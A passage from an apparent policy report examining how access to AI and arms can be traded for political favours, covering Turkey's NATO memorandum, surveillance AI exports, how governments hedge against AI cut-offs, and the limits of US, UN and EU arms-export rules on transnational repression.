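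The memorandum comes close to meeting the four conditions for a bargaining chip. Turkey made demands, tied its consent to them, and lifted its veto on the invitation when the two countries signed. Some of the demands concerned security threats that allies could reasonably discuss, but sending back a journalist would have done nothing for NATO's defence. The assurance was weak, though, because Turkey still had to ratify each country's membership and could go on asking for more. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden only in March 2024.

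Turkey sought help against exiles as a buyer of arms, not a supplier. It wanted Swedish and Finnish weapons, and it could also ask for extraditions because it could block both countries from joining NATO. The courts limited the bargain, because ministers could promise to consider each request quickly but not what judges would decide. An authoritarian host would have found it easier to guarantee extradition.

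### Could AI access pay for the same favour?

Governments could in theory offer AI access in exchange for help against exiled dissidents, as they might offer trade or arms, but the case for expecting this rests on inference. A country might refuse to change its alliances to keep American models because it could replace them, yet still agree to deport one journalist, since a government with weak courts loses little by doing so.

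That favour can quickly become harder to obtain if a court intervenes or another government retaliates, as the United States did when it imposed visa restrictions on Thai officials responsible for returning the Uyghurs. Hosts in Kopchick's incidents were also about 33 percentage points less likely to be complicit when the exile had citizenship or asylum. A government that would hand over a recent arrival might refuse to hand over a citizen for the same number of chips.

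China would have the clearest reason to ask for such help, since Freedom House counts it as the world's leading perpetrator of transnational repression. But it has little AI access to withhold, and little need to offer AI as an inducement while it can offer trade and investment. It might have more access to withhold if it went ahead with the limits on foreign use of its leading models that it was considering in the summer of 2026. The United States controls far more access to AI but has fewer exiled critics to pursue.

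The United States is more likely to face customers that pursue their own exiles and expect Washington to overlook it. In Kopchick's main model, there was more repression where the origin state relied on the host for arms, and reliance on American chips could create a similar relationship. Gulf states have promised huge investments alongside their chip deals, which gives American officials a reason to avoid confronting them. *How to Combat Transnational Repression*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that host governments' competing geopolitical interests often stand in the way of justice, citing the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. American law can bar arms sales to states that harass people in the United States, but the Commerce Department did not mention human rights when it explained why the UAE deserved easier access to chips.

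### AI as a tool for finding exiles

AI systems could also directly help an origin state silence exiles, whether or not anyone bargains over access to the systems. The best-documented trade in such tools is in facial recognition software, which converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and looks for close matches among the faces that cameras have recorded. A government with an exile's passport photograph could find the person this way if it could also search the cameras in the city where they live.

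In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 AI trade deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. To separate demand for surveillance from demand for technology in general, Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment.

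Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition than this comparison would predict, and more likely to buy it from China. Strong democracies still signed more deals on average, at 18.2 per country against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, but only about 9% of their deals were with Chinese suppliers, compared with about 26% for the other group. American exports did not skew measurably towards either group.

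Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more of these systems from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and they did not buy more of China's other advanced technology then, so they probably wanted the systems for political control. Companies may have kept some sales secret, especially American companies selling to repressive governments, but the comparisons between China and other exporters still held when Beraja and colleagues excluded the United States.

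All of this concerns governments watching people at home. Beraja and colleagues did not study exiles, and their data do not show whether Chinese officials can see what a camera system in another country records. A host that has bought such a system could use it to find a foreign dissident for an ally, but the ally would still need the host to run the search or give it access. The trade therefore probably makes cooperation more effective, but cooperation is still necessary. A supplier's staff might make such searches easier. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped African governments spy on political opponents.

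Spyware already lets governments follow exiles without the host country's help. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found the Israeli program Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. It gave Saudi agents access to his files, emails and chats, including discussions with Khashoggi. Michaelsen thinks the Saudi government quite likely decided to go after Khashoggi after monitoring those conversations. People still had to read the messages Pegasus collected. Existing language models could translate and sort years of chats from thousands of phones and identify who was organising what.

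*The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that a growing market in surveillance has already made it easier to pursue exiles, and that technological change will probably make the problem worse. Frontier models could make it easier still. A company that hosts a model can check for requests to identify a dissident from a photograph or to map a diaspora group's members, but nobody outside can do that when a security service runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

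The UAE shows why this matters for chip exports. According to Michaelsen, its authorities cooperated with seven origin states between 2014 and 2020, more than Turkey, Thailand or Russia did. IFES, an organisation that supports elections, also lists the UAE among the governments that have forcibly returned dissidents to fellow autocracies. In one case, the Emirati cybersecurity company DarkMatter spied on the Saudi women's rights activist Loujain Alhathloul while she was living in the UAE. Police in Abu Dhabi later seized her and sent her to Saudi Arabia. Since July 2026, UAE government agencies have been able to receive American AI chips without a licence. There is no public evidence that they have used those chips against exiles, but a rule aimed only at smuggling would not detect such use.

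Better tools could also reduce how much help an origin state needs from a host. It may soon be able to find exiles, read their messages and frighten their contacts from its own territory with little more than a computer. It will still need the host's police to arrest exiles and send them back, unless it is willing to risk an abduction. If AI makes surveillance easy, governments may ask their partners for fewer favours but know exactly which exiles they want handed over.

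## How are dependent states protecting themselves?

A state that relies on foreign AI can reduce the harm a cut-off would do to it, for example by keeping a second model ready, or it can increase the harm to the supplier. Governments were already trying both when foreigners lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. European governments were doing so partly because of a 2025 dispute over a single email account.

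### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to serve the person named. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

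Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court itself. Its statement confirms that Khan lost the service but leaves open who decided to disconnect him. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

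The sanctions covered services of every kind and were aimed at the court's cases, so email was not a bargaining chip here. But an American order had deprived an official in the Netherlands of a basic tool of his job, and no European authority had a say in it. The June shutdown seemed to confirm the danger. A French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch", according to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

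### What each kind of protection costs

The main options differ enormously in price. The dollar figures in the table below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the timings are rough judgements.

| Option | Cost | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access by contract or treaty | Negotiation, plus whatever the supplier wants in return | Months to years | The supplier's government can override it |
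| Several suppliers | Extra contracts, testing and staff time | Weeks to months | Most of the best suppliers answer to Washington |
| Open-weight models run at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months, if chips are available | The models trail the best closed ones |
| A large national or pooled data centre | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Years | The chips are imported |
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars now, and perhaps $1–3 billion per model by late 2027 | Years | The leaders keep moving |

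A guarantee is the only option that would preserve access to the best American models. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to ask for published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if supply stops. They also advise customers to seek contracts that give them notice and time to move. But a contract cannot oblige a company to break its own country's law. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. This helps most if the company can keep serving customers while the case proceeds, but Anthropic switched off its models within hours.

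A treaty binds the supplier's government directly, though a later president may abandon it. The history of satellite navigation suggests that even close allies do not fully trust such promises. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by funding its own system, Galileo, while China set up BeiDou and Russia restored its older GLONASS network. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI assurances to be harder to believe, because the models belong to private firms with obligations to shareholders and creditors.

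Using several suppliers is quicker. *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026), a commentary by a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded Sakana AI, argues that restricting one model loses much of its strategic value if customers can easily switch to another. But a ministry that switches between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still relies on companies that are all subject to the US government.

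Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice the second country is China, and many governments will not send sensitive work to a Chinese company, so the fallback matters more for them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise regularly practising the switch to the fallback and storing its weights at home, since a foreign website that offers them can close as easily as a hosted service.

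The fallback also needs hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. A country also has to decide which work needs a frontier model and which can use "good enough" AI. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford found that governments had often not settled this. A model a few months behind the frontier is probably adequate for sorting network activity logs or reviewing ordinary code, but not for finding security flaws before attackers do.

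Open-weight models also carry a political risk. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies opposed the idea in a letter to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member firms. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that the United States could end up regulating which foreign models its allies may use, so both a country's supplier and its fallback could be under American control.

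National data centres protect against a shortage of computing power, a problem that a stored model does not solve. A foreign provider that runs short may serve its home market first. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that building data centres to escape American clouds mostly shifts a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. About 70% of the national AI projects it tracked have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

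Several countries can share the expense of developing alternatives to American AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* goes further and proposes that governments make binding commitments to buy from one another's companies. This would give new suppliers dependable customers, but they would still take years to build products comparable to American ones.

A determined government can build a model as good as last year's best, because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, reproducing a 2023 model whose training took tens of millions of dollars would have cost less than ten million in 2026. Staying at the frontier requires paying for ever larger training runs and hiring researchers whom the leading companies also want. Woodward and Rogoyski see no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to doing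 this independently.

### Build or buy

The policy analyst Anton Leicht concludes that middle powers, countries with real resources but no frontier developer, should stop trying to build frontier models and instead negotiate to import them. He separates three dangers. A supplier might raise its prices, which a country can resist by avoiding lock-in to one vendor. It might ration supply when chips are scarce, which a country can prepare for by drawing computing power from several places, including some at home. It might also cut the country off. Leicht thinks that no affordable policy removes this last danger entirely, but that a few secure data centres for national security work would limit the damage.

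Leicht favours a "compute for access" deal, backed by both governments, in which a country hosts data centres that an American developer needs and the developer guarantees models for the state and reliable terms for local companies. Leicht thinks the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal came closest to this, but it has stalled. That is not an encouraging precedent, since Britain is among the allies best placed to get such a deal. Leicht also expects a complete cut-off to be a last resort because it would damage American credibility. In June 2026, however, that risk did not stop Washington from acting on a security worry within a day or so.

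*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks another of Leicht's essays and the wider school of thought behind it. Caffarra, an economist, argues that tying European industry to American laboratories will lead to further capture, and scorns proposals that Europe should offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to companies it already depends on. The worry is reasonable, because a host country commits land and electricity at the start, while the developer can revise its models and prices every year. But an American company with billions of dollars of equipment in a country also has a reason to lobby against cutting that country off.

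How much a country should spend on either approach depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), sets out four scenarios based on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far those models stay ahead of cheap substitutes such as open-source models.

Fast progress with a large gap produces **Chokepoint World**. In this scenario, the leading laboratories learn to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its models move further ahead of China's. National security agencies then push to limit who can use the most powerful systems. Allied governments may get special access, but the public will not. The best option for some middle powers is to control something that the American AI industry needs.

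The three other scenarios are **Tiered Access**, **Transform or Die** and **Adopt for Advantage**. In Tiered Access the gap is large but progress is slower, so countries would have more time to negotiate over who gets what. In the other two the gap is small, so nearly everyone can get good models and a country's success depends on how well it uses them. Progress is fast in Transform or Die, and a country that delays could lose whole industries. Early adopters still do better in Adopt for Advantage, where progress is slow.

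Open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier and all models are improving quickly, so 2026 looks closest to the Transform or Die scenario. That would favour spending on adoption and fallbacks. But a four-month gap matters more the faster models improve, so the world could move towards Chokepoint World even if the gap stays at four months. Winter-Levy argues that controlling some part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the scenarios most dangerous for middle powers.

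### What governments have done since June 2026

Some of Europe's best-known measures came just before the shutdown, not in response to it. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package with two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the headline sums as an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and very large computing centres. Most of these sums are targets for investment the Commission hopes to attract, not public budgets. Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve the Cloud and AI Development Act.

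Soon after the shutdown, France and Germany jointly called for European AI sovereignty, as Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported on 17 June. On 30 July, the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running advanced models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the public funding at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, the EU could give up to €500 million to each of four sites and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones. The EU would therefore contribute at most €5 billion, and national governments would have to supply the rest of the public funding.

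The schedule for the EU's AI gigafactories has already slipped. Bids were due on 12 November, with winners expected in early 2027 and construction starting that year, but the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, extended the deadline a week beforehand. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives closing dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. The centres will also depend on American hardware. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the bidders, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with Washington.

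In late November, the EU was also considering a fund to invest in European technology companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, the EU's envoy for industrial AI told the Commission that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (*Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, Euronews, 2026).

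On 2 December, seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory, with the Commission's support. It will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The countries also plan to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

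These sums are large for a research institute but small for a frontier developer. A hundred million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski describe 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. The laboratory's founders say it will look beyond large language models to research that is too long-term for venture capital. That is a better use of the money than a small imitation of OpenAI, but it relies on a new approach that may never work. The named private partners also include AMD, an American chipmaker.

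Britain launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies in April. In June it published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer planned for 2030. British firms are also building an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. It will be trained on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain has bought most of the protection that money can buy, and that its remaining problem is diplomatic because it cannot buy a promise of continued access on its own.

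The largest programmes outside Europe began long before June. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has trained its own open-weight Falcon models. The country still relies on American chips, and in the month after the shutdown it secured easier access to them instead of looking for another supplier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls this aligning, one of four strategies alongside specialising, sharing and hedging. Kazakhstan hedged that summer by joining both the American and the Chinese coalition.

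India has concentrated on using AI. Its government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages for use in health and education, and in 2026 it agreed to host a supercomputer paid for by the UAE and built with American chips. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) draws on India and the UAE to argue that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend solely on Washington or Beijing. The supercomputer illustrates both points, since India gains computing power but needs to stay on good terms with the UAE and the United States to keep it useful.

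### What dependent states could withhold

A recipient that controls something the supplier needs can withhold it if the supplier breaks a promise, a serious penalty that written guarantees often lack. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for printing chips. Chatham House treats it as the model for how a country can gain influence by specialising. If ASML stopped deliveries, American AI companies would eventually run short of new chips.

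The threat would work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have for as long as they could maintain them. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which are not part of the dispute. ASML's machines contain American technology too, so Washington could retaliate against the company. The Dutch government would probably use this power only in an extreme dispute, but that possibility gives American officials a reason to avoid one.

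Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but it can't easily threaten to withhold them from the United States because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Its factories still protect it, even if its government never says so, because the United States would damage its own AI industry by letting Taiwan come to serious harm.

Gulf states can offer money and cheap energy, both of which American companies need to build data centres. They have the most influence before they invest. Once a Gulf fund has paid for a data centre in Texas, it cannot easily get the money back, and Americans still control the chips it wants. Paying over several years, as the chips arrive, would protect it better. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, believes Australia could use its minerals and renewable energy in a similar way, preferably alongside other countries.

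The European Union's main asset is its market, because American developers need foreign revenue. The Cloud and AI Development Act would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) notes that this could further annoy Washington. The EU might also bargain with the preference by relaxing it for a supplier that guaranteed access. A threat to shut out American models would be much less convincing, because European companies would lose the access that the EU is trying to protect.

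Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, including to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies may not comply, as Tech Brew warned before the powers took effect.

The Act helps Europe most with models it can already buy. Inspectors could test whether a model helps people attack a power station, but engineers there would have no right under the Act to use the model to find the station's weaknesses. The law covers models that companies place on the European market, so a developer could avoid the duty by not offering its most powerful model there. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it cannot make a company keep a model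 on sale.

### Is partial independence worth the money?

Critics argue that most sovereign AI projects will produce expensive, second-rate models. Leicht says these projects fail slowly, because a government that has spent a few hundred million euros on a national champion does not want to admit a mistake. It waits another year and puts off negotiating for imports. It may also push its ministries and companies to use the local product, which makes them less competitive. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country with a tight budget would almost certainly get more protection from fixing basic security weaknesses than from training models.

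A fallback that falls short of the best model is still useful if it makes refusing a demand less damaging. The country in the earlier example would lose $1 billion in a half-year cut-off and would concede up to $0.5 billion to avoid one. If it spends $100 million on computers and open-weight models that preserve half of what it would otherwise lose, a cut-off would cost it $0.5 billion, and the most it would concede would fall to $0.25 billion.

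The fallback also works when the supplier is not bargaining, as in June 2026. It saves $0.5 billion in a cut-off, so it pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off during the fallback's lifetime is more than one in five. A government that thinks the risk is lower might still buy it, because its computers can do useful work in the meantime.

The same arithmetic makes trying to match the frontier hard to justify. A 100,000-chip cluster would cost at least three times what this country could lose in the cut-off, not counting researchers' pay. The case for building is stronger if many countries share the cost or if a cut-off could last for years, which is the best argument for pooling. Leicht accepts a version of this, suggesting that European allies could keep the French developer Mistral going as a joint fallback, as long as they did not shield it from foreign competition or expect it to reach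 the frontier.

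## What limits do arms-export laws set, and do they work?

Exiles have fewer ways to resist a supplier than dependent states do. Arms-export laws are one of the very few they have if the supplier overlooks what its customer does to critics abroad. Most of these laws restrict sales based on the buyer's conduct, such as torturing prisoners, bombing civilians or harassing opponents in other countries. None of the main ones directly forbids a supplier from asking for a political favour in return for weapons, but they can rule out some bargains by making a sale illegal whatever the buyer offers.

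| Rule | Who decides | When it applies | What follows | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6, US Arms Export Control Act | The president | The president determines that a country shows "a consistent pattern" of intimidating or harassing people in the United States | No arms sales, credits or licences under the Act | The president need not make a determination |
| State Department Leahy law | The secretary of state | "Credible information" that a security unit committed a gross violation of human rights | No assistance to that unit | The secretary reports that the government is taking effective steps to punish those responsible |
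| Defense Department Leahy law | The secretary of defense, consulting the secretary of state | The same | No Defense Department assistance to that unit | Corrective steps, emergencies, or a waiver in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Congressional review | Congress | The sale exceeds a set value | Congress can vote to block it | Presidential veto or emergency declaration |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | The exporting government | It knows the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes | It must refuse | None in the text |
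| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | The exporting government | "Overriding risk" of serious harm, such as grave human-rights violations | It must refuse | It weighs the risk itself |
| EU criteria on human rights and the laws of war | Each member state | "Clear risk" of use in internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war | It must refuse | It weighs the risk itself |

### The American laws

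Congress added section 6 to the Arms Export Control Act in 1981, after the death of Chen Wen-chen, a Taiwanese professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Chen died in a fall from a building in Taipei, shortly after police there questioned him for 12 hours about his political activities in the United States. *Human Rights* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, traces the law to hearings on his death.

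The U.S. Code section *Foreign intimidation and harassment of individuals in United States* bars government-to-government arms sales, loans and private export licences for any country that the president determines is engaged in a "consistent pattern" of such acts. It protects anyone in the United States, citizen or not. The section is only two sentences long, and it does not define a "consistent pattern" or set a standard of proof. A president who wants a sale to go ahead needs no waiver and can simply make no determination. The ban covers only exports under the Arms Export Control Act, so it does not apply to goods that the Commerce Department licenses, including AI chips.

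The Leahy laws target individual units of a country's security forces, so Washington can cut off one police battalion and keep arming the rest, which makes the penalty easier to impose. Under the State Department's version, the ban ends if the foreign government takes steps to bring the unit's offenders to justice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights*. The Defense Department can also make exceptions for disaster relief and national security emergencies, but it must report them to Congress within 15 days (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

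State Department staff who vet units look for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by officials. They told GAO that they do not specifically look for transnational repression and that some forms of it would probably not count. For example, an officer who phones an exile's mother to threaten her has committed none of those four abuses.

The Leahy laws are also limited to "assistance", which in practice mostly means aid rather than weapons a government buys with its own money. According to GAO, the United States authorised about $66 billion in arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. American funds paid for only about $3 billion of that, all of it for Egypt, so a ban on assistance would have reached less than 5% of the total.

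Congress can try to block any arms sale. For most countries, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice before concluding a government sale of major defence equipment worth at least $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Both houses can then pass a joint resolution against the sale, but the president can veto it, so opponents usually need a two-thirds majority in each house. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had never blocked a sale this way.

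Congress came close to blocking arms sales in 2019. President Trump had declared an emergency to skip the congressional review period for about $8 billion in weapons, mostly for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, less than a year after Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and the EU criteria

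The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Article 6 forbids a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or another of the exporter's treaty obligations. It also forbids a transfer if the exporter knows, when authorising it, that the weapons would be used for the gravest international crimes. A government can rarely be certain of that in advance, so most difficult cases fall under Article 7.

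Article 7 requires an exporter to assess whether its weapons could be used to commit or help commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, among other harms. The exporter may take into account measures that would reduce the danger, such as a joint monitoring programme. It must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains, but the treaty doesn't define that phrase. If alarming information emerges after a government has approved an export, the treaty encourages the government to reassess the approval but doesn't require it to.

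The Arms Trade Treaty has no court or inspectors of its own, and two of the largest arms exporters have not joined it. Russia never signed. The United States signed in 2013 but did not ratify, and in 2019 Trump announced that it would not become a party. China joined in 2020.

EU governments also follow a 2008 Common Position, which replaced a voluntary 1998 code and contains eight criteria. They must refuse a licence if it would breach their international obligations, if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment for internal repression, or if the sale would prolong a conflict or threaten regional peace. They must also consider the buyer's attitude to terrorism, the risk of diversion and whether the buyer can afford the weapons. A government that refuses a licence tells the others. Any government that wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years must first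 consult the one that refused, but it can still approve the sale.

The Common Position allows governments to consider their own commercial interests but forbids those interests from affecting how they apply the criteria. Each government decides for itself whether it has complied.

The European and UN rules are poorly suited to cases where governments pursue exiles, because they mainly cover how a buyer might use a particular weapon. Saudi Arabia did not need a fighter aircraft to kill Khashoggi, so a licensing official could approve the aircraft without finding any risk to exiles. Section 6 avoids this problem because it concerns the buyer's conduct, whether or not the weapon plays a part in the harassment.

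### Section 6 and a murder plot in New York

The plot to murder Gurpatwant Singh Pannun, an American citizen who campaigns for the Indian state of Punjab to become independent, is an unusually well-documented case of transnational repression. *Indian National Pleads Guilty To Plotting To Assassinate U.S. Citizen*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the prosecution's account. Vikash Yadav worked for India's Cabinet Secretariat, which houses the country's foreign intelligence service. In May 2023 he allegedly recruited Nikhil Gupta, who called himself a drug and weapons trafficker, to arrange the murder.

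Gupta found a hitman who was really an undercover American officer. Yadav agreed to pay $100,000, according to prosecutors, and an associate delivered $15,000 of it in cash. Yadav also supplied Pannun's home address. Gupta wanted the killing done quickly, but not around the Indian prime minister's state visit to Washington that June.

Gupta pleaded guilty in February 2026, and a judge sentenced him on 20 November to 235 months in prison (The New Indian Express, *Indian national sentenced to 19 years in US prison*, 2026). India has denied involvement (Inquisitr, *Nikhil Gupta gets 235 months for plot to kill Sikh separatist leader*, 2026).

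Pannun was clearly an individual in the United States, and a plot to murder him for his politics is hard to call anything less than intimidation. It is less clear that India showed a "consistent pattern". Two days before the state visit, gunmen killed Pannun's associate Hardeep Singh Nijjar outside a Sikh temple in Canada. Gupta told the undercover officer that Nijjar had also been a target and that "we have so many targets". But section 6 counts only acts against people in the United States, so a president's lawyers could disregard Nijjar's death. Pannun said in August 2026 that American and Canadian police had warned him of a new threat to his life. The threat would help to show a pattern only if investigators traced it to the Indian government.

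India's responsibility is also in question. Gupta's plea establishes his own guilt, but the claim that Yadav, an Indian official, directed him is still an allegation. Nobody had arrested Yadav on the American charges by February 2026. Section 6 sets no standard of proof, so a president would not have to wait for a trial and could rely on secret intelligence.

The process would most likely stall at the president's decision, however strong the evidence. A determination would halt every new sale and licence to India under the Act, which offers no smaller penalty. Washington wants India as a counterweight to China, and has since brought it into Pax Silica. In June 2026, four months after Gupta's plea, the Pentagon notified Congress of $428.2 million in support for India's howitzers and attack helicopters, according to IANS's *US clears $428 million India defence support deals* (2026). In its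 justification, the Pentagon called India "a major defense partner", according to Prokerala's *US clears $428 million India defence support deals* (2026).

Other governments, such as China's and Iran's, fit the words "consistent pattern" much better. In April 2023 the Justice Department charged 40 Chinese police officers with harassing Chinese nationals in the United States, and it has charged several people over Iranian plots against a dissident in New York. But the United States does not sell arms to China or Iran, so a Section 6 determination against either would have no effect.

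### How one senator delayed the drones

The Pannun plot did delay an arms sale to India, but through a custom rather than section 6. The State Department tells senior members of the foreign affairs committees about large sales before formally notifying Congress, and it usually waits if one of them objects. Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate committee, objected to a sale of 31 armed drones, which NDTV valued at $3.99 billion. The Wire reported that Congress had blocked the sale for two months over the plot.

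Cardin gave way in February 2024. In return, the Biden administration assured him that India was committed to investigating the plot thoroughly and cooperating with American prosecutors, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chair Cardin Statement on Sale of MQ-9 Drones to India*.

This resembles using arms as a bargaining chip, but to protect a dissident instead of silencing one. The drones posed no particular danger to Pannun, so the demand for an investigation went beyond the risk of supplying them. The sale depended on the answer to that demand and moved forward once Cardin had it. It is unclear whether anyone told the Indian government that it would not get the drones without cooperating, because Cardin negotiated with American officials.

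The concession was also modest. India did not have to hand Yadav over, and Cardin lost most of his leverage when he approved the sale. Still, one senator's informal objection achieved more than section 6 had in four decades, because the State Department had to answer him before it could proceed.

The custom isn't binding, so the State Department can ignore an objection. In February 2025, it notified Congress of more than $7 billion in weapons sales to Israel despite the objection of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee. Legis1 concludes, in its summary of a May 2026 Congressional Research Service update, that the Trump administration has found a reliable way around congressional review.

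### Has any president used section 6?

GAO found that no president had made a section 6 determination against any country between 1981 and mid-2023. It searched executive orders, presidential certifications and congressional records, and interviewed officials at the departments involved. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (July 2026) repeats this finding but shows no sign of a new search. A determination since mid-2023 is unlikely, because the president would have had to report it to Congress and the country concerned would have lost its US arms supplies.

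It is harder to know whether any president considered using the ban, because presidents must report a decision to apply it but not a decision against it. Michael Glennon, a law professor and former Senate lawyer, pointed out this weakness to Congress in 1985. He suggested requiring the president either to make a written determination whenever a country met the standard or to report every year on each country that harassed people in the United States.

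In the early 1980s the State Department, the Justice Department and the FBI had a procedure for sharing information on harassment so that the State Department could make recommendations to the president. The procedure had lapsed by 2023, when GAO could not find an official who knew of any work on section 6. State Department staff started drafting new procedures after GAO asked about it, and GAO reported that they were still developing them in June 2025. GAO also found that, as of February 2026, Congress had not considered changing the reporting rule.

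Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt, the three buyers in the $66 billion total, each appeared in at least two of three reports that GAO consulted on governments that pursue their critics, including those based in the United States. That was reason enough to consider whether any of the three met the legal standard, though it does not prove that any did, because some incidents happened outside the United States or were isolated.

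### What four democracies sold to abusive governments

Exporters might quietly refuse the most dangerous sales, following the spirit of their rules without formally invoking them. Johnson and Willardson, in *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers*, tested this on exports from the United States, Britain, France and Germany between 1976 and 2009. They reasoned that a government worried about repression might refuse to sell an abusive regime armoured vehicles but still sell it air-defence missiles, which are of little use against a crowd.

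They therefore ranked weapons by how easily a government could turn them on its own people. Air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery came lowest among land weapons, followed by towed artillery, tanks and armoured vehicles. Among aircraft, bombers and support planes came lowest, and combat and transport helicopters highest. They scored each importer's human-rights record from 0 (best) to 8 (worst), using reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. They then used an ordered logit model to estimate how that score changed the odds of a sale, or of a sale higher up the ranking, controlling for the buyer's economic size, political system, conflicts, alliances and past dependence on the supplier.

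| Supplier | Land weapons | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.07 | +0.14 |
| Britain | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| France | −0.15 | 0.04 (not significant) |
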